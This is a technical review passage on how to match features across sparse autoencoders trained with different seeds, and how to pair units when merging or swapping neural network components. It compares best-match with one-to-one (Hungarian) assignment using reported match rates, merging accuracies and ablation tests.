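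Paulo and Belrose then compared nine SAEs and found that about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new SAE, only $0.58^8$, or 1.3%, would have no counterpart. So some features reappear in nearly every run and others in hardly any.

### Both rules on the same SAEs

Paulo and Belrose also labelled shared features by maximum cosine instead of the Hungarian assignment, and the proportion of shared features was essentially unchanged. Most features had the same cosine under both rules. Where the maximum was higher, the Hungarian assignment had paired the best match with another feature. The mean score was slightly higher under maximum cosine, but the two means followed very similar trends as dictionary size, $k$ and training length varied.

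Gerasimov and colleagues made the reverse check. They applied their main rule, best match on decoder vectors with a threshold of 0.7, to 96 TopK SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. When they replaced best match with the Hungarian assignment, the two sets of matches had an overlap of 0.978, calculated as the number of matches found by both rules divided by the number found by at least one.

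The assignment can only lose matches, so an overlap of 0.978 means it loses at most 2.2% of them. That would lower the average reappearance rate from 75% to about 73% at the lowest.

The training recipe matters far more. In the same GPT-2 layer, the share of features that reappeared in at least 95% of the runs was 62% for TopK SAEs that kept 32 features per input and 50% for those that kept 80. It was 81% for one SAE that used ReLU and a penalty on activations, but that SAE reconstructed the activations less well.

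The 75% for GPT-2 and the 42% for Pythia are not directly comparable. Paulo and Belrose also required a match on the encoder, and their dictionary was twice as large. In their experiments, larger dictionaries overlapped less.

### Why the rules agree

Both layers have 768 dimensions. By the chance formula given earlier, the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given feature would have a cosine of only about 0.16 with it. The probability that a single random direction has a cosine above 0.7 with the feature is less than one in $10^{100}$.

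Collisions are common among features without a real counterpart, but those features fail the threshold under either rule. Suppose the best match of feature A1 is B1, at 0.45, but B1's real counterpart is A2, at 0.95. The one-to-one assignment pairs B1 with A2 and leaves A1 with another feature at 0.15. Both of A1's scores are below the 0.7 threshold, so the match rate stays the same. Paulo and Belrose saw this pattern among the features whose best match already had a partner.

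The match rate can fall only if several features of A have cosines above the threshold with the same feature of B. If $k$ features all have a cosine of at least $t$ with one partner, their average cosine with one another is at least

$$\frac{k t^2-1}{k-1}.$$

The sum of the $k$ vectors has a component of at least $kt$ in the partner's direction, so its squared length is at least $k^2t^2$. That squared length also equals $k+k(k-1)\bar c$, where $\bar c$ is the average pairwise cosine among the $k$ features.

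At a cosine threshold of 0.7, three features that share a partner must have an average cosine of at least 0.24 with one another, and ten must average at least 0.43. Most features of an SAE are much less similar. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, measured an average absolute cosine of 0.043 between the features of an SAE for Pythia-70M, compared with 0.035 for random directions. But two features can share a partner even if they are perpendicular, because the direction halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with each. One-to-one and many-to-one matching can therefore still disagree where one SAE merges two features that the other keeps separate.

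In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) give more evidence that matches above 0.7 are real. They trained SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M from three seeds and compared their decoder vectors using best match. With 64 active features per input, 64% of features had a match above 0.7 in both other SAEs. When they randomly rotated the other SAE's decoder vectors, no match exceeded 0.7, so the chance level was zero.

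Lim and colleagues found that crowded features reappear more reliably than isolated ones, the opposite of what they expected. They measured crowding as a feature's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. When a feature that reappears is compared with one that doesn't, the first is more crowded about 82% of the time. However, collisions are also most likely in crowded regions, where a feature might clear the threshold by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart.

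To test for such false matches, the researchers compared activations. The median correlation between a feature and its best match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for its second-best match. The correlation with the best match was 0.95 in the most crowded tenth of features and 0.87 in the most isolated tenth, so the crowded features seem to have real counterparts. Near-duplicates were also rare, though directly counting the features that share a partner would better test how much an exclusive matching rule would change the results.

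### Where the agreement would end

A lower threshold allows more collisions to count. At 0.5, up to four mutually perpendicular features can share a partner, and at 0.3 up to eleven can. Chance matches appear only at much lower values. Between two unrelated SAEs with 32,768 features in 768 dimensions, a threshold of 0.15 gives each feature about half a partner by chance, on average. Best match would then find partners for 39% of the features, and the Hungarian assignment for about 32%. A stricter threshold allows fewer collisions, since two features that share a partner at 0.9 must have a cosine of at least 0.62 with each other.

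The chance calculation also assumes that directions are spread over the whole space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that rarely reappear are more concentrated, with an effective dimension of about 59% to 65% of the full 768. This raises the best cosine expected by chance only to about 0.2. Chance matches would be more likely if a group of features lay within a few dimensions. In three dimensions, a random direction has a 15% chance of having a cosine above 0.7 with a given feature.

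Some features may reappear across seeds only as a group. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other SAEs. They reproduced the effect with artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained on these data recovered the other 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because different runs divided the plane differently. Under both best match and one-to-one assignment, most of the features in the plane would appear to be missing, much as neurons do when they correspond only as groups.

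Mean scores include the features that a threshold would exclude, so they depend more on the matching rule, and they need a baseline under any rule. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained a TopK SAE on artificial data to recover 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions. After Hungarian matching, its average cosine with the true directions was 0.181. The chance formula gives 0.157, so the SAE had learned almost nothing about the individual directions. The score would be the same if the SAE had recovered about 3% of them exactly and the rest were at chance. With 3,072 true directions, the average was 0.982.

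A low mean similarity is easy to overlook when the SAE otherwise seems to work. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) compares every score with that of random dictionaries on the same measure. In low-compute runs, reconstruction could appear to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random level.

One-to-one matching and best match would also give different results if features were duplicated, because best match lets all the copies share one partner. The results would also differ for SAEs of unequal width, because one-to-one matching must leave some of the larger SAE's features unmatched.

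### The cost of an exact assignment

EleutherAI reported that SciPy's assignment routine took 8 hours and used more than 300 gigabytes of memory for SAEs with 131,000 features. A single copy of the similarity matrix takes up 137 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry, so the reported memory is enough for more than two copies.

If the running time grows with the cube of the number of features, one assignment between two SAEs would take about 7.5 minutes with 32,768 features each and about a minute with 16,384. Comparing nine of the Pythia SAEs requires two assignments for each of 36 pairs, or about nine hours. Comparing all 4,560 pairs of the 96 GPT-2 SAEs would take about three days on one machine. That is practical for a single study, but hard to justify for a change of at most two percentage points. Doubling the size from 131,000 to 262,000 features would raise the time to 64 hours and the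 memory to more than a terabyte.

A quick way to check whether exclusivity matters is to run best match and count how many features above the threshold share a partner. If 100 matched features have 97 distinct partners, keeping one feature per partner leaves 97 exclusive pairs above the threshold, so an exclusive rule need not lose more than three matches. The Hungarian assignment could lose slightly more because it maximises the total score rather than the number of pairs above the threshold.

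### Requiring the encoder to agree

Two features with the same decoder vector can still activate on different inputs, because the encoder vector and bias determine when a feature activates. Paulo and Belrose's test for shared features guards against this, but this safeguard is a separate condition from exclusivity and can remove many more matches.

Jedryszek and Crook report both best-match rates and full-test rates for the same SAEs. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, 48.3% of the features had a best match above 0.7 by decoder vector, but only 1.7% passed the full test with both assignments. For Pythia-70M, the rates were below 10% and below 2%. Unlike best match, the full test requires exclusive partners and also uses the encoder. The two matching rules agree closely in other SAEs, which suggests that the encoder accounts for most of the gap. An assignment on the decoder vectors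 alone would show whether it does.

Adding a penalty on large weights raised the two Pythia rates to about 50% and 35%. These rates cover only features still in use, and the penalty eliminated most of the dictionary. With 40 active features per input, 1,699 of 16,384 features remained. The number of shared features therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller improvement than one would expect from the rise in the rate from 2% to 35%.

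Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They applied the test in two steps, first counting the features for which the encoder and decoder assignments gave the same partner, then counting those whose two cosines also exceeded a threshold. The table gives the results at 50 million tokens. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that applies the limit on active features to a whole batch of inputs.

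| Model and SAE | Same partner | Both cosines above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 82.5% | 61.7% | 41.4% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 84.7% | 72.8% | 49.5% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 79.9% | 65.9% | 42.5% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 69.4% | 61.6% | 38.1% | 14.9% |

For Qwen3-8B, the threshold determines which kind of SAE looks more reproducible. BatchTopK SAEs have the higher rate at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, but ReLU SAEs have the higher rate at 0.7.

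The gap between the first and last columns is even wider with less training data. For Gemma-2-2B with BatchTopK, the two assignments agreed on 66.6% of features after 5 million tokens, but only 2.2% had both cosines above 0.7. At 50 million tokens, the figures were 83.5% and 28.9%. Ghosh and colleagues describe agreement between the assignments as identifying a feature's counterpart before the SAE has fully recovered the feature.

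The encoder and decoder assignments can also agree when the SAEs share no features. If every feature's encoder vector points the same way as its decoder vector, the two similarity matrices are identical and both assignments return the same partners, even for two unrelated SAEs. Many SAEs, including those of Paulo and Belrose, start training in this state. The chance level for agreement alone may therefore be high, depending on how much the encoder and decoder directions have diverged during training. One agreeing pair, with an average cosine below 0.2, consisted of a feature for the word "average" in statistical text and one for mathematical formatting.

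EleutherAI reports that requiring both cosines to exceed 0.7 excludes more than 99% of the features whose two assignments disagree, and chose the threshold for this reason. Also requiring a common partner therefore removes very few of the remaining features.

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether such pairs also have the same effect on a model. For each of two vision models, Li paired features across SAE seeds by Hungarian assignment on the decoder vectors. Li then removed one feature's contribution from the model's activations, separately removed its partner's, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first feature's change.

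| Layer | Pairs tested | Both cosines above 0.7 | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 2,560 | 512 | 304 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 2,560 | 1,338 | 1,057 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-width SAE | 2,560 | 2,016 | 1,790 |

Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, but in DINOv2's layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs above that threshold failed. Li also copied the SAEs, keeping the decoder vectors but shuffling the encoders. None of the 640 pairs passed, even though all their decoder cosines were exactly 1. A match on decoder vectors alone is therefore good evidence that a direction reappears, but weaker evidence that the whole feature does.

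### SAEs that share their starting weights

The match rate between two SAEs can also be high because they began with the same weights. Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in it started from the same random seed. Balagansky and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm to align these SAEs' features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the good results probably depend on the shared seed. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so features that start out alike may remain similar during training, as probably happened in the pruning study.

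*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* estimated the size of this effect using best match at a strict threshold of 0.9, averaging the rates in both directions. After training on about 200 million activations, SAEs from different seeds matched on 19.8% of their features, while two SAEs with the same starting weights but a different order of training data matched on 30.0%. During training, the match rate rose for SAEs from different seeds and fell for the pair with the same starting weights, which matched completely at the start. A shared start therefore probably matters most for SAEs with little training. The comparison uses 15 pairs with different seeds but only one pair with the same start.

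The SAEs in the training-data study probably shared their starting weights too. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe in detail, the matched features have the same index in both SAEs (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other). Even one such match would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started independently, since each dictionary has at least 16,384 features. If the SAEs did share starting weights, the match rates measure how far extra data moves an SAE from a common start, and rates between independently started SAEs could be lower.

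Different seeds do not make two training runs fully independent. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all used the same data order for every seed. Lim and colleagues note that this probably makes the features easier to match, so their match rates may be higher than for SAEs that differ in both starting weights and data order.

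## Merging networks and swapping units as tests of a pairing

Researchers can also test a pairing by averaging the weights of paired units and measuring how well the merged network performs. Another test is to remove a unit, separately remove its partner, and compare the effects on the output.

### Why merging needs exclusive partners

To merge networks A and B, one moves B's units into the positions of their partners in A, then averages the weights:

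$$W_\ell^*=\tfrac12\big(W_\ell^A+P_\ell W_\ell^B P_{\ell-1}^\top\big).$$

Here $W_\ell$ holds the weights of layer $\ell$, $P_\ell$ reorders that layer's units, and $P_{\ell-1}^\top$ reorders their incoming weights to match the new order of the layer below. Reordering alone does not change B's output, because the next layer applies $P^\top$ to undo it. This works because $P^\top P$ is the identity matrix (notation from Tatro, Chen and colleagues, 2020, *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*).

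Best match lacks this guarantee. Suppose B has three hidden units with activations $b_1,b_2,b_3$ and its output is $2b_1+3b_2+5b_3$. If a one-to-one assignment pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, the reordered network computes $3b_2+2b_1+5b_3$, which is the same function. If best match instead pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B3, the rearranged network contains B1 twice and lacks B2. Its output is $4b_1+5b_3$. In matrix form, the map and its effect on the next layer are

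$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M^\top M=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal of $M^\top M$ counts how often each unit of B is chosen. Only a permutation makes every count 1. Halving the outgoing weights of the two copies of B1 would correct the double counting, but B2's contribution would still be missing.

### Safe Crossover

Uriot and Izzo tried both rules. Their aim was to improve genetic algorithms, which create new networks by combining two parents. They trained 400 networks on MNIST and 400 on CIFAR-10, each from its own random starting weights, and formed 200 pairs per dataset. The MNIST networks had one hidden layer of 512 units, and the CIFAR-10 networks had three of 100 units. After aligning each pair, they computed

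$$\theta_t=(1-t)\,\theta_A+t\,\theta_{B'},$$

where $\theta_{B'}$ is network B with its units rearranged and $t$ runs from −0.25 to 1.25.

Alignment clearly helped. On CIFAR-10, the parent networks were about 40% accurate. Averaging them without alignment reduced accuracy to 10%, which is chance for ten classes, while averaging them with alignment reduced it only to about 25%. On MNIST, pairing units by correlation gave networks with very low error all the way from one parent to the other.

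Uriot and Izzo take the MNIST result as a sign that the units correspond one to one. Their own count makes this doubtful, since on average only 203 pairs of units per pair of networks, or 40% of the layer, had a correlation of at least 0.7. A merged network can apparently work well even if many units lack a close counterpart, perhaps because those units contribute little.

The paper plots accuracy for both best match and one-to-one assignment, but its text reports no numbers for the comparison and draws no conclusion from it. The study is therefore good evidence for aligning units before averaging, but not for choosing one matching rule over the other.

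The curves should differ most clearly at $t=1$, where one-to-one assignment returns B with its accuracy intact, while best match returns a version of B with some units duplicated and others missing. At $t=0.5$, theory doesn't predict which rule should do better, because best match loses some of B's units but averages each unit of A with the most similar unit in B.

The similarity score also mattered. Uriot and Izzo tried a second method based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), the technique behind SVCCA. For each pair of correlated weighted sums, it matches the two units with the largest weights, one from each sum, and moves on to the next candidates if either is taken. This method is also exclusive, but it did worse than ordinary correlation on MNIST and better on CIFAR-10.

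### Aligned paths and Git Re-Basin

In the same year, Tatro and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm for a related purpose. Researchers had found that a curved path often connects two trained networks in the space of all possible weights, with nearly constant loss (the error that training minimises) along the way. Tatro and colleagues looked for the best such path to any reordering of the second network:

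$$\min_{\phi,P}\ \mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathcal{L}(r_\phi(t))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad r_\phi(0)=\theta_1,\quad r_\phi(1)=P\theta_2 .$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the path, $\phi$ describes its shape, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The path must end at a network equivalent to the second one. Unlike a permutation, a many-to-one map does not guarantee this.

They chose the permutation by correlating activations before searching for the path. In experiments with three datasets and three network designs, this gave better paths than leaving the units in their original order. Optimising the permutation and the path together changed the permutation little, so the correlation-based pairing was already close to a local optimum. The supporting theorem shows only that alignment lowers an upper limit on the loss along the path, which doesn't guarantee that the loss itself falls.

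Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that if two sufficiently wide networks are trained on the same task, reordering the units of one is enough to keep loss low along the straight path between their weights. The networks could then be averaged with little harm to performance. Git Re-Basin, published by Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa in 2022, pursues this idea by matching units with similar weights, so it needs no input data. Stoica, Bolya and colleagues (2023) report in *ZipIt! Merging Models from Different Tasks without Training* that networks merged with Git Re-Basin still lose considerable accuracy. They say a later method, REPAIR, does better by matching activations and correcting the scale of the merged network's activations.

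### Merging units within one network

Stoica and colleagues' ZipIt method lets a unit be paired with a unit from either network. It pools the $n$ units of A and the $n$ units of B, correlates every unit with every other, and repeatedly pairs the two most correlated units that are still unpaired. By default, each unit belongs to only one pair. Each of the $n$ resulting pairs becomes one merged unit whose activation is the average of the two.

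Suppose networks A and B have three units each. A1 and A2 are near-copies of each other, B2 and B3 are near-copies of each other but unrelated to A1 and A2, and A3 resembles B1. A one-to-one assignment between the networks can pair A3 with B1, but must then pair A1 and A2 with B2 and B3. ZipIt pairs A1 with A2, B2 with B3, and A3 with B1, so its three merged units keep nearly all the information in the original six. Matching each unit in A to the most similar unit in B would not help, because A1 and A2 have no good partner in B.

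Stoica and colleagues compared ZipIt with Git Re-Basin and with an optimal one-to-one assignment based on correlations. The two networks in each pair had learned different classes, and the merged network had to choose among all of them. The table gives the merged network's accuracy in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 5 + 5 classes | CIFAR-100, 50 + 50 classes | ImageNet, 200 + 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
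| One original network alone | 48 | 42 | 36 |
| Averaging without alignment | 43.0 | 17.0 | 0.3 |
| Git Re-Basin | 46.2 | 40.9 | 3.1 |
| One-to-one assignment | 58.4 | 42.8 | 8.6 |
| ZipIt, all layers merged | 79.1 | 54.9 | 8.6 |
| Both networks run separately | 87.4 | 73.5 | 63.3 |

Allowing units to pair within the same network raised accuracy by 20.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 12.1 on CIFAR-100, but made no difference on ImageNet. The gain was small, from 35.7% to 37.1%, for pairs of networks trained on separate datasets of dogs, pets and birds.

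Redundancy within each network probably explains the difference. On CIFAR-100, ZipIt worked best when at least 80% of the merged units were allowed to come from a single network, but this allowance had little effect on ImageNet. Wider networks also have more spare units to merge. On CIFAR-100, ZipIt and the one-to-one assignment performed identically in networks less than four times the standard width. In wider networks, ZipIt approached the 75% accuracy of running both networks, while the assignment levelled off at about 45%.

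The paper also has a theorem for networks with one hidden layer of $h$ random units and $d$ inputs. Entezari and colleagues had shown that some permutation keeps the loss from merging to the order of $h^{-1/(2d+4)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If a share $\Gamma$ of each network's units is redundant, merging within networks multiplies this limit by

$$(1-2\Gamma)^{1/(2d+4)}\quad\text{for }\Gamma<\tfrac12 .$$

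With ten inputs and a quarter of the units redundant, the factor is 0.97, which is hardly an improvement. When half the units are redundant, the limit drops to zero, because each network needs only half of the layer and both fit side by side. The theorem therefore supports the general idea but can't explain a gain of 20 points.

ZipIt can also leave the later layers unmerged. Merging only the first 22 of 50 layers raised ImageNet accuracy from 8.6% to 55.8% but required about 55% more computation. The paper's main reported improvement of 20% to 60% over earlier methods reflects both partial merging and the new pairing rule, so the fully merged networks in the table give a fairer comparison of pairing rules.

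Larger groups did not help in the same way. K-means clustering, which can put any number of units into one group, gave 29.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, worse than averaging without alignment. Merging units within a network helps when they are nearly the same, and unrestricted grouping may average units that are not. Finding the optimal pairs instead of choosing them greedily raised accuracy only from 79.0% to 79.6%, and took 11 minutes instead of about a second.

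These experiments are a hard case for one-to-one pairing because networks trained on different classes are likely to have units with no counterpart. Networks trained on the same task should have fewer such units, so one-to-one pairing should reduce accuracy less. Accuracy after merging is also an imperfect measure of correspondence, because averaging weights can distort the size of the activations even when the pairs are good. Stoica and colleagues therefore recalibrated the networks under every method.

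### Removing a feature and its match

Removing one feature at a time avoids these side effects of averaging. In the test described earlier, Li did this for matched SAE features, measuring the relative difference between the effects of removing a feature and removing its match:

$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\lVert\delta_{\text{match}}-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in output from removing the first feature, $\delta_{\text{match}}$ is the change from removing its match, and the sums run over a set of images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. The pass counts given earlier amount to 12% in layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% in SigLIP and 70% in the half-width SAE. The three settings kept the same order when the limit was changed to 0.1 (7.5%, 34% and 61%) or 0.5 (16%, 46% and 75%).

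Pairs very rarely pass by chance. Li repeated the matching with SAEs whose decoder vectors stayed random. This control lets the Hungarian algorithm select good pairs, as it does in the real comparison. None of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. Swapping the matches among the sampled features also produced no passes in 4,608 pairs.

Largely the same features passed with each of the other SAEs. In the three settings, 50, 211 and 368 of the 640 sampled features passed with their matches in all four other SAEs. If every feature in a setting had the same independent chance of passing with each match, about 0, 19 and 153 would have passed with all four.

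The pass rate depended strongly on cosine similarity in a fourth SAE setting, which Li used to develop the test. The table groups pairs by the lower of their encoder and decoder cosines.

| Lower of the two cosines | Pairs | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or less | 1,112 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 147 | 3 | 2% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 156 | 10 | 6% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 243 | 136 | 56% |
| Above 0.9 | 902 | 889 | 99% |

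The usual threshold of 0.7 for shared features is therefore too low to show that two features are interchangeable. The geometry explains why. At the layer where the features are removed, the relative difference between their contributions is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' activations, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. The best possible ratio is $r=c\rho$, which leaves a difference of $1-(c\rho)^2$. This is at most 0.25 only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. With a decoder cosine of 0.7, the difference is at least 0.51, even if the two features always activate together.

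Later layers can change the effects, but they seldom changed the result. Applying the same limit of 0.25 at the layer itself correctly predicted the result at the output for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. In DINOv2's layer 6, this took about 0.01 seconds per pair instead of 1.08. One pair had a difference of 0.18 at the layer but 0.45 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on new images, so the output is still worth measuring for important pairs.

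### Replacing features across layers

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, pair SAE features from different layers of one language model. They test the pairs by replacing each original feature with its match and measuring how well the model still predicts text. To find the matches, they represent each feature by the set of activation vectors from the contexts where it is strongest, and measure how far one set would have to move to become another. They then apply a best-match rule, which pairs each feature with the nearest one.

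Substituting matched features between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma-2-2B gave a loss of about 2.748 both with this method and with two others that compare decoder vectors, although a language model judged 59% of this method's pairs to be similar in meaning and only 17% to 20% of the others'. One likely reason for the similar losses is that each comparison used only 100 sampled features, which may have little influence on the model's predictions. The methods also use different similarity measures, so even a large gap in loss would not have shown whether exclusive partners are better than shared ones.

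### One partner or several

Li's experiment allows a more direct comparison because it also replaces the assigned match with features chosen in other ways. Greedy selection picks up to eight features from the other SAE, one at a time, choosing whichever most improves the fit to the original feature's contribution. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, fits a weighted sum of all the features in the other SAE. The table shows how many of the 2,560 pairs pass with each replacement.

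| Setting | One-to-one match | Up to eight features | Weighted sum of all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 | 304 | 345 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 | 1,058 | 1,104 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half width | 1,790 | 1,795 | 1,852 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, full width | 1,038 | 1,042 | 1,103 |

With a limit of one feature, greedy selection works like best match, since two features can choose the same partner. Li reports that 40.5% of the pairs passed in this case for the full-width SAE, the same share as with the exclusive assignment. Requiring exclusive partners therefore had practically no effect on the pass rate, as in the earlier comparisons of match rates between seeds.

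Larger groups rarely helped with features that had no close match. Among pairs with either cosine at or below 0.7, the weighted sum passed the test for only 2 of 2,048 pairs in DINOv2's layer 6, 4 of 1,222 in SigLIP and 11 of 544 in the half-width SAE. Greedy selection usually found no feature worth adding. If these features had split into a few narrower ones, the sum of those narrower features should have reproduced them.

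This is consistent with the finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable features can recur as a group. Even when a group recurs, a single feature in one SAE may not match any fixed weighted sum of the other SAE's features, because each feature also activates on its own set of inputs. Removing the whole group from each SAE would better test whether the groups correspond.

ZipIt makes large gains on CIFAR because wide layers contain many similar units and the merged network has room for only half of the combined units. A strict one-to-one rule wastes that space by keeping near-copies apart and averaging unrelated units. But allowing several partners changes little between SAEs of equal width trained on the same activations, because most features either have one close counterpart or cannot be reconstructed even from many features.
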